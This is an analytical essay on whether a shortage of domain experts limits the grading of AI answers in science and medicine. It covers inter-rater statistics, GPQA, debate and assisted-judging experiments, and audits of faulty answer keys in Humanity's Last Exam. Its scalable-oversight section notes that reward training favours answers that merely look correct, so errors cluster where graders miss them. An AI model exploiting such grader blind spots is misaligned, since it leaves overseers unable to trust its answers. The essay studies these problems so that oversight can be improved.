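# Expert scarcity as a limit on grading AI answers in science and medicine

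## What grading a specialist answer requires

Grading an AI system's answer means deciding whether, or how far, it is correct. Most people can do this for everyday questions, with a search engine if they need one. For highly specialized questions in science or medicine, the grader usually has to be a domain expert, meaning a person with advanced training in the question's narrow field, and some fields have very few. A shortage of experts could stop humans from telling good AI answers from bad ones, but experts' fees, mistakes or disagreements could do so sooner.

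*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 hard academic questions collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. One question is about a pair of small oval bones in a hummingbird's tail, each set in the flat sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The model has to say how many paired tendons this bone supports. If it replies "three", an anatomist who has dissected hummingbird tails could mark the answer. A heart surgeon could not, and most ornithologists would probably have to check the anatomical literature first. But anyone with the answer key can mark it in a second.

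Producing an answer, checking it against a key and judging it without one are different jobs that call for different people. The contributor who wrote the hummingbird question produced its answer, and had to supply a detailed rationale along with the number. Phan and colleagues then used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check each reply against the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction for a decimal. Lay people can also check answers against a key, at least in some fields. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to legal questions, two of its authors marked a model's answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They reached very similar marks without specialist training in law.

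Longer answers are harder to check. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, asks open questions that draw replies of 100 to 400 words. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that experts first write guidance for each question on what counts as correct, partly correct and incorrect. A language model then marks the answers. It is told to treat the guidance as exhaustive and not to use outside information, so a good answer that the guidance doesn't cover will lose marks.

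New research results and real patients come with no answer key, so the grader needs the expertise to judge the answer. Sometimes one person's expertise is still too narrow. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can say with confidence that it is not cardiovascular. The paper shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such rejections. Each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who is responsible for one of the K options and either confirms or rejects it. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the rejected option, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q = 0.9, the estimate is 0.7. At that accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many rejections as confirmed answers to reach the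 same precision. It also measures only the model's overall accuracy, which is little help to someone who needs to know whether one particular answer is right.

### Why the grading matters

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that graders approve, so models also learn from graders' mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that such training favours whatever looks correct to the human judge, and that the surviving errors will cluster where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Safety testing also depends on accurate grading, because an institute can't tell whether a model can give competent help with something dangerous unless it knows which answers are competent. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two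 definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 described the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues in 2022 described it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills, which allows for the possibility that no amount of human oversight will be good enough.

Experiments on this problem usually rely on experts to check the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed tasks at which specialists succeed and unaided lay people fail, so that experimenters can check whether lay people with some form of help get the right answer. Nobody can run that check on a question the specialists can't answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this a "dependency trap", because people most want AI where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, but they need that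 same judgement to know whether they can trust the AI. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there was no documented case as of October 2026 of a frontier AI company using these oversight protocols in production.

### Three senses of "ungradable"

People who call an answer ungradable may mean any of three things.

Scarcity here means that nobody can hire a qualified grader at an acceptable price. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on testing automated graders, puts the cost of labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. How scarce graders are depends on how narrowly "qualified" is defined. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a paper on ways of grading long research answers, distinguished near expertise from deep expertise and used only five annotators because qualified scientists were so expensive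 to recruit.

Grading can fail even when qualified graders are available, if they are wrong too often for their marks to be worth much. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have readily agreed to mark a denial of the aether wrong.

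Qualified graders can disagree because the question itself is unsettled. A question is a contested item when competent experts still differ after seeing the same evidence and each other's reasons. *Metric Match* notes that this problem would remain even with unlimited human labelling. Such disagreement can change a result a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites one in which an automated grader agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%.

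The three senses need separating because they call for different responses. Money helps with scarcity. Better evidence, more time per answer or a confirmed outcome helps with error. On a contested item, a grader can truthfully do no more than record how opinion divides. Error and disagreement are hard to tell apart from the marks alone, because either can lead two experts to mark the same answer differently. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen observe that such a split may come from bad grading guidance or a bad grader, and that finding out means reading the graders' explanations by hand.

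The binding limit is the constraint that would improve grading most if it were loosened. A hospital might want 1,000 AI answers about heart disease graded but have enough cardiologists' time for only 100. If the cardiologists grade well and agree with each other, doubling their hours doubles the number of answers the hospital can rely on, so scarcity is the binding limit. If they disagree on four answers in ten, doubling their hours produces twice as many grades but leaves the same share in dispute, so the shortage, though still real, is not the first problem to fix.

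### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark. It has a well-known defect: two graders who mark carelessly will still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. For two graders and two possible marks, the agreement expected by chance is the product of the graders' rates of marking "correct" plus the product of their rates of marking "wrong" (*Beyond kappa*). The table shows two pairs of graders, each of which marked 100 answers and agreed on 84.

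| | Each grader marks half correct | Each grader marks a fifth correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "correct" | 42 | 12 |
| Both mark "wrong" | 42 | 72 |
| The marks differ | 16 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50 |

In the right-hand column, most of the graders' matches come from the easy task of rejecting bad answers. Of the 28 answers that at least one grader accepted, they agreed on only 12. A grader who marked every answer wrong would still match a careful colleague 80% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Hard specialist tests often produce mostly wrong answers, so high percent agreement on such a test is, by itself, weak evidence that the grading is reliable.

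*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) had six medical experts mark 200 open-ended answers each, with the reference answer beside them, and compared their marks with a model's. The kappa was 0.649, so a reference answer does not remove all judgement from marking free text. Whether that kappa is good is a matter of convention. The study calls it substantial, but on McHugh's stricter scale, reported in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate and 0.40 to 0.59 is weak. The lay markers of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* reached 0.88 with each other, which is strong on McHugh's scale.

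Kappa can be low even when graders agree often, if almost all the answers get the same mark. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was only 0.04 because almost every trial had randomised individuals. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a trial was of good quality, and kappa was 0.74 because the marks were more evenly divided. Zec and colleagues recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, whose chance term cannot exceed one half. For two marks, that term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share marked "correct". For the table above, AC1 works out at 0.68 in the left-hand column and about 0.76 in the right-hand one, so it ranks the pairs of graders in the opposite order from kappa.

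*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reasonably points out that when two experts reject most answers because most really are bad, kappa does not reflect that knowledge. But the clinical-trial data also show a risk in switching to AC1. For the type of trial design, AC1 was 0.78 and kappa only 0.23. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one, so the low kappa was the better guide. Graders of specialist answers face the same risk, so it seems safest to read kappa together with percent agreement and the share of answers marked correct.

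Agreement statistics, such as kappa, do not measure whether a grader is correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong tool for choosing an automated grader when the right marks are known, since it measures only how consistent two markers are. Two graders who share a misconception can get a perfect kappa of 1. When the right marks are unknown, an automated grader is usually judged against how well experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) computes kappa for all ten pairs of its five expert annotators and compares the automated grader's kappa with that range. A kappa of 0.6 between machine and expert is poor if the experts reach 0.9 among themselves, but about as good as can be expected if they reach only 0.6.

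### The scarcity argument and its rivals

The argument that expert scarcity is the binding limit has four premises:

1. Non-experts cannot grade specialist answers.
2. Experts can.
3. There are too few expert hours for the answers that need grading.
4. No tool stretches those hours without losing accuracy.

The conclusion depends on all the premises. Premise 1 needs a qualification, because the hummingbird question shows that a non-expert with a sound key can mark a short answer well. The argument must therefore be limited to answers without a key, long answers that a key only partly covers, and the writing of the keys.

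One rival view is that disagreement among experts limits grading before scarcity does. This view challenges premise 2, because if competent graders disagree on the answers that matter, adding a second expert puts in dispute a grade that had seemed settled. On this view, scarcity even hides the problem, since a study with only one grader per answer can't observe disagreement.

Another objection, natural to economists, is that money will attract enough experts. Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes, split into 50 of $5,000 and 500 of $500, along with co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted. That drew contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and the prize money came to only $200 for each of the final 2,500 questions. But this is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it seems, because the contributors chose what to write about, so every question came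 from someone who already knew the subject. Someone grading answers to whatever a model is asked has to find the right expert after the question comes in, such as an anatomist for the hummingbird question.

The last rival view is that rubrics (written lists of the points a good answer makes) and automated graders make the shortage unimportant. Li and colleagues see a role for automated graders as assistants that do routine marking and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to clinicians. The AI Security Institute already works somewhat like this. Its testers typically collect five answers to each question, so a set of 300 questions would yield 1,500 answers from a single model. For a new system, they typically have experts mark 50 answers per question set to check whether the automated grader's marks still match the experts'. They repeat this check because a grader that marks a weaker model's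 answers well may not do so for a stronger model. If experts could also mark just 50 of every 1,500 answers on harder material, premises 3 and 4 would both be much weaker, since how many expert hours are "too few" depends on how many answers each hour can cover.

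## How well non-experts can check specialist answers

The first premise of the scarcity argument is that non-experts cannot grade specialist answers. If they could do it with a search engine and some patience, the shortage of experts would matter much less. The best-known evidence comes from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a science test that David Rein and colleagues presented in 2024.

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Rein and colleagues wanted questions that a person could not answer just by searching the web, so they tested them on experts in the relevant field and on skilled people from outside it. The outsiders could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on a typical question. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that the outsiders chose the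 right option 34% of the time and the experts 65%. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

Anyone picking at random would score about 25%, so much of the outsiders' 34% could be luck. To estimate how much, suppose that a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected score is then k + (1 − k) × 0.25, which rearranges to:

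k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

By this formula, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%, or 65% if we use the experts' higher score.

The formula treats every answer as either known or a blind guess, but people often have partial knowledge. Someone who could rule out one wrong option on every question, but never knew the answer, would score 33%, almost exactly what the outsiders scored. If the outsiders were like this, they would be much worse graders than the 12% suggests. Someone who knows an eighth of the answers can grade those properly, while someone who can only rule out one option can reject a model's answer only when the model chooses that option. The formula can also understate what people know, because a tempting wrong option may attract those who half understand the question and push their score below what guessing would give.

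### The Diamond subset

Leaderboards usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, a question qualified only if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. This is a sensible way to find hard questions with clear answers, but it also creates part of the gap between experts and non-experts.

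Suppose the three non-experts guess on every question. At most one of them will be right on 84% of questions, and those questions pass the non-expert half of the filter. The guessers' average score on the questions that pass is only 17%, which is below chance because the filter has removed the questions that two or more of them guessed correctly. The expert half of the filter raises expert scores by removing questions that experts got wrong, so Diamond can't be used to measure how often experts make mistakes.

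Published human scores for Diamond therefore need careful reading. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another leaderboard, gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but Zollicoffer and colleagues give those figures for GPQA as a whole. The 34% can't be right for Diamond, because the selection rule allows at most one of three non-experts to answer each question correctly, which caps their average at 33.3%. The UK AI Security Institute's notes on its own version of the test, *GPQA*, give an expert baseline of 69.7%, and a figure of 81.3% is also in circulation. If the experts whose answers were used to select the questions got them all right, lower figures must come from other experts or from a looser version of the rule.

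Models have passed all of these figures. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, 96.3%, close to the 96% OpenAI had reported in September. It missed about seven of the 198 questions, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

These scores create a problem for anyone who grades by working out the answer and comparing it with the model's. If an expert is right 74% of the time, a model is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then in 100 questions the model alone will be right on about 25 and the expert alone on about three. So when they disagree, the expert will usually be wrong. This is only an illustration, since the 74% comes from the full set and the 96% from Diamond, but even an expert who scored 81% would reject about six correct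 answers for every wrong one caught.

An expert grading a model's answer would probably read its reasoning, and might see from it that their own first answer was wrong. The GPQA experts did something similar when they looked back at their work. They recognised about a quarter of their errors as clear mistakes, and excluding those raises their accuracy from 65% to 74%. An expert's test score is therefore a poor guide to how well that expert can grade, and the same may be true of non-experts.

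### Judging an answer instead of producing one

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could work out by hand which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 does. Likewise, someone who couldn't solve a chemistry problem might still be able to follow a model's solution, look up the facts it relies on and notice if one is false. GPQA did not test this, because its non-experts had to choose an answer themselves, without a solution to examine.

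Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with their errors marked, notes that even domain experts often struggle to verify AI solutions. *Confirmation bias* cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models frequently failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one themselves. A solution to a specialist problem can likewise be mostly true but contain one wrong step that only a specialist would question.

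In 2022, Anthropic ran an experiment it had designed in which non-experts could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions that specialists can answer. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test that participants took under a time limit. On both tests, people with the assistant did substantially better than people alone, and better than the assistant alone. The result encouraged people to think that non-experts could manage such questions with help.

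A person using an AI model can score higher than either would alone, even if the person can't tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model is right 60% of the time, whatever the question. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest without judging its answers, together they score 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%.

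*Confirmation bias* re-analysed the data from 2022 and found that, on MMLU, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation with the assistant were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This is evidence against the idea that careful cross-examination produced the gains, although people may also have talked longer about harder questions. If the gains came from combining the person's knowledge with the model's, they will shrink as models cover more of what people know, until the person can add only judgement.

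*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments, designed so that participants would know little about the subjects. The questions each had two possible answers and covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an artificial language that almost nobody speaks. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a participant who always accepted its answer would score 75% without doing any grading.

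In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, then questioned the model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, a large improvement, but it was still significantly lower than if they had accepted whatever the model said.

The average doesn't show how often people caught the model's errors, which matters most to a grader. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) ended with the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the model had itself switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. Participants therefore uncovered about a fifth of the errors through their own work. They also rejected roughly 18% of the model's correct answers.

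Half the participants had first read the model's best case for each of the two options. They scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, which was not a reliable difference overall. They did better than the rest when the model was wrong, but that analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. It makes sense that someone who has seen a decent argument for the other option would be slower to defer to the model.

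These people had a median of only seven minutes per question and no access to the web. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers could use the web but not other AI systems. Each researched 48 questions over several weeks, aiming for about 20 minutes per question, after seeing GPT-4's answer and explanation. One group also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. That group scored 73% and the other 74%. Experts who looked at the suggestions thought only about 40% of them were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

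Searching the web also made participants trust GPT-4's answer more, even when it was wrong, although their trust rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. *Confirmation bias* proposes that confirmation bias explains the increase. A long answer contains many claims, most of them true, and each one that checks out makes the conclusion seem more reliable, even if the conclusion depends on the one claim that nobody checked.

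This pattern extends beyond lay people questioning chatbots. *Confirmation bias* also describes a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI of various kinds. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair typically did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the person, but did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. If this carries over to grading, AI assistance will be most useful to people who can already grade better than the model, who are the experts in short supply.

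### Critiques and debates

A non-expert who chats with a model still has to find the weak points in an answer, so several researchers have tried having AI systems point them out. *FindTheFlaws* recounts an earlier experiment in which people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided. A lay reader can check those critiques by comparing the summary with the original text, but may have nothing useful to compare with a disputed step in a chemical synthesis. Being able to check matters because AI critics can report problems that do not exist, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) warn in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A non-expert who believes every critique will therefore reject good answers.

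Debate is an attempt to deal with this. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one. Many of the encouraging early results came from reading tests in which the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, so a debater could win by quoting the relevant passage. Quoting often can't settle specialist questions in science, because the judge might read the right passage and not understand it.

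*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test on scientific subjects. Across five experiments, 507 non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar developments, such as mirror-image biological molecules or controlled nuclear fusion. Roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn, and chose again. In a comparison experiment, participants could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some runs and the false one in others.

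| Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate. Debate and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains in accuracy. Group discussion added nothing to what people had already learned from the debate. On this evidence, having several lay judges vote separately is a better use of their time than having them discuss as a group.

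The gain from debate could be due to chance. Guessing would score 50%, and with only about 100 people in each experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve simply by returning to chance. It finished nine points ahead, a difference small enough to be luck with groups of this size. More confident judgements were more accurate. When the researchers pooled the debate and discussion groups and kept only judgements made with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose to 75%, but little more than a quarter of the judgements met that threshold.

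The task may not have required much expertise. Participants had to judge developments they had not heard of, but they did not have to follow a long chain of reasoning. If allowed a search engine, they could have looked up many of the statements, such as whether a particular fusion reactor had set an energy record. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the task was structurally simple. They also wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources and did not have domain experts check them. If lay judges reach only 58% on material like this, it seems unlikely that a short debate would let them grade answers to GPQA questions.

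People do better on scientific controversies that have been in the news. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges prompted to imitate people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues found a wider gap, with GPT-5.2 picking the true statement 85% of the time before reading any debate and 90% afterwards. In both studies, replacing the lay person with a model would have given more accurate verdicts. This supports using automated graders, which have problems of their own, but it doesn't show that non-experts can grade.

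Non-experts usually do better with aid than they did before it. In the 2022 experiment they also beat the model whose answers they were judging, but their own knowledge may explain that. In the two experiments designed to leave them little such knowledge, they did no better than the model. The comparison with the model matters most to someone deciding whether to employ them, because a grader who always agrees with a 96%-accurate model is right 96% of the time but never finds an error. To be worth paying, a grader has to reject wrong answers much more often than right ones. The participants who chatted with the model in *Confirmation bias* rejected 38% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones. At those rates, if a model got 960 of 1,000 answers right, they would flag about 15 of the 40 wrong answers and about 173 of the right ones. An expert would then have to check 188 flagged answers to find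 the 15 errors, and another 25 errors would go unflagged.

This screening may still be useful, since an expert would review 188 answers instead of 1,000, and 8% of them would be wrong rather than 4%. But it isn't reliable enough when nearly all the errors must be found, as in medicine. The estimate is also somewhat optimistic, because many of the people who caught errors did so when the model, an older OpenAI system, contradicted itself under questioning. A better model would probably do this less often, and its remaining mistakes would be more consistent and harder to spot.

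The premise therefore holds for typical non-experts on hard questions, with or without the help researchers have tried so far, but it may not hold for every non-expert. *Confirmation bias* included a group of ten people who researched the same 48 questions on the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The scores of those who had seen the answers were clustered closely around 74%, as one would expect if most of them relied on the same advice.

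A score of 43 out of 48 is hard to attribute to luck if the person's true accuracy is 73%, even though it was the best result among only ten people. A minority of gifted researchers may be able to check specialist answers in fields they never trained in, provided they don't look at the model's answer first. *Confirmation bias* describes an attempt to pass on this skill by training GPT-4o on 72 records of how the best two had worked, but the model's answers did not become more accurate. Employers could instead look for more such people and pay them less than a surgeon, but they would have to test candidates on specialist questions, and experts would have to write the answer key.

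## Wrong answer keys in expert-written exams

The second premise of the scarcity argument is that experts can grade specialist answers. Answer keys offer one way to test this premise, because an expert who writes a key is grading answers in advance. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer loses the mark, however carefully someone applies the key. Humanity's Last Exam suits this test well because specialists wrote its questions and answers, other specialists reviewed them, and three separate teams have since looked for errors.

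### How the exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, organised the exam. They wanted questions that the best models of the time couldn't answer, so contributors had to try each question on several models before submitting it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

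Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then picked questions from their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews, with comments to help the contributor improve it. This left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, the organisers and the most careful of the first reviewers chose the final questions, of which 2,500 are public.

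No stage of the review required a reviewer to work out the answer independently. Phan and colleagues asked reviewers to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but excused them from this check if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. They expected a whole review to take three to five minutes. Reviewers scored questions from 0, for those to discard, to 5, based mostly on difficulty and how much revision was needed. A reviewer who doubted the answer could choose "unsure". On the hummingbird question, most biologists could see within five minutes that the answer should be a small whole number, but not whether the contributor had given the right one.

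In GPQA's Diamond subset, by contrast, a wrong answer key survived only if the expert validators made the same mistake. Checking 13,000 questions that way would have taken far more expert time. The organisers instead asked the public to report errors after release and checked each report themselves, consulting the question's author when they saw fit.

### Audits by critics and organisers

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published the best-known outside audit in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. FutureHouse used its search agent, Crow, and independent experts to compare the recorded answers with published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on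 how one interpreted the question or the evidence. FutureHouse itself put the contradicted share at 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points.

One of the stronger examples asks how long a pharmacist may keep using a single-dose ampule after opening it in sterile conditions. The recorded answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for single-dose vials, so an ampule would have to be used immediately. The text of the standard can settle this question, and it seems to contradict the recorded answer.

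Another question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, eat besides prey. The recorded answer is nectar, and the contributor wrote that several papers had documented this. FutureHouse found reports of related insects feeding on nectar but none of snakeflies doing so. The search shows that supporting evidence is hard to find, which is a much weaker objection than evidence against the answer.

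The organisers had already run two audits of their own before release. In each, auditors worked through a sample of questions in full and discussed any errors they flagged with the organisers and the question's author until they all agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as open-ended ones and those that relied on rounded numbers. They then audited a new sample and found an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public exam.

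The published accounts of these audits don't match. Phan and colleagues report 300 questions per audit and describe the auditors as expert reviewers from leading American universities. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the later version published in *Nature* by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), reports 200 questions and describes the auditors as students from top universities. If they were students, the term "expert disagreement" overstates their expertise. A random sample of 200 would also leave a margin of about five points either way, so the true rate could be as low as 10% or as high as 20%.

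After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers did a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions. The disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as faulty.

| Audit | Questions | What counted against an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Conflict with published papers | 29% |
| Organisers | Sample of the whole exam | Objection left after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
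| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Objection left after several reviews and the author's reply | About 18% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Objection from any one reviewer | 25% |

Most of the gap between 29% and 18% seems to come from the counting rule. Changing that rule moves the organisers' own figure by seven of the eleven points, and the remaining four are barely more than FutureHouse's margin of error. The two sets of questions also differ somewhat, so the figures need not match exactly.

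Counting every lone objection as an error will overstate the number of errors. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound answers, independently of one another, about 14% of sound answers will draw at least one objection (1 − 0.95³). The organisers justify using several reviewers by noting that, in several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or basic concept that was essential to confirming the answer.

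But a lone dissenting reviewer may be the one who has read the decisive paper. Discussion solves this if the better-informed person prevails, but one participant is the question's author, who has co-authorship and perhaps a prize at stake. Discussion also starts only when someone flags an error, so it can clear a correct answer that was wrongly flagged but can't catch a wrong answer that nobody questioned. For both reasons, the organisers' method seems more likely to understate the errors than to overstate them.

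The organisers also replied that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory work, which outsiders often can't check in the literature. They added that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for proof that the answer was true. Both replies may explain why FutureHouse failed to confirm an answer, but neither shows that the answer is right. If a key rests on one person's unpublished experiment, other experts can grade with it only by trusting that person. Both kinds of question are also hard to reconcile with the instruction to reviewers that every question should have an "objectively correct, univocal answer".

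Neither side is neutral. The organisers are defending their own exam, while FutureHouse makes tools for searching the literature and treated the literature as the standard. The organisers have no reason to exaggerate their errors, so 18% is a sensible minimum estimate of the error rate in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse's 29% is better read as the share of answers with serious published evidence against them, though some of those answers may still be correct. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse responded to its findings by releasing a smaller, vetted set of questions.

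### Checking and repairing every question

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions and tried to repair the faulty ones. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written rationale separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed all of this and passed a question only if there was positive evidence that both it and its answer were sound. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 (27%) passed.

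In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to each fixable question, and models suggested others. The in-house experts then chose among these proposals or combined them. A repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain", each labeled with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist needed to resolve it.

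These totals don't mean that 73% of the keys were wrong. Some repairs changed only the rationale, which isn't used for scoring. Others fixed notation. In computer science, formatting accounted for 95% of the wording faults in repaired questions.

The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions had a fault that could affect marking. Repairs should change a model's score only on questions whose wording or answer changed, so dividing its gain on the whole exam by its gain on those questions gives their share of the exam. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the changed questions, which gives a share of 26%. Four of the other six models with published figures also give about 26%, and the other two give 24% and 29%. The teams therefore seem to have changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of these changes were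 minor, but the uncertain questions probably include more wrong keys.

The results for biology and medicine allow a rough comparison with FutureHouse. Zhai and colleagues judged the answers wrong for 38% of the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage. If 27% of questions in these subjects passed, as in the exam overall, then about 28% of all answers in these subjects were wrong, close to FutureHouse's 29%. But the pass rate in these subjects may have been different. If half had passed, the share of wrong answers would be 19%.

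One of the repaired questions described a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The new key places it in the midbrain, where the nerve begins. A neurologist would probably have noticed the problem within five minutes, so in this case a reviewer from the right specialty would have helped more than a longer review.

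A repaired computing question is less clear-cut. It concerned a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips can round numbers differently in the two steps. The new answer, always, is right in theory, but an engineer might see the original result on a real machine. The repair arguably settles whether the question is about theory or practice, rather than correcting a mistake.

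Zhai and colleagues report that the repairs raised scores by an average of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. The wrong keys had made every model look considerably weaker than it was. The ranking did not change after the repairs, but some gaps shrank. DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained 11.5 points on the whole exam, went from 5.1 points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking to 1.8 points behind.

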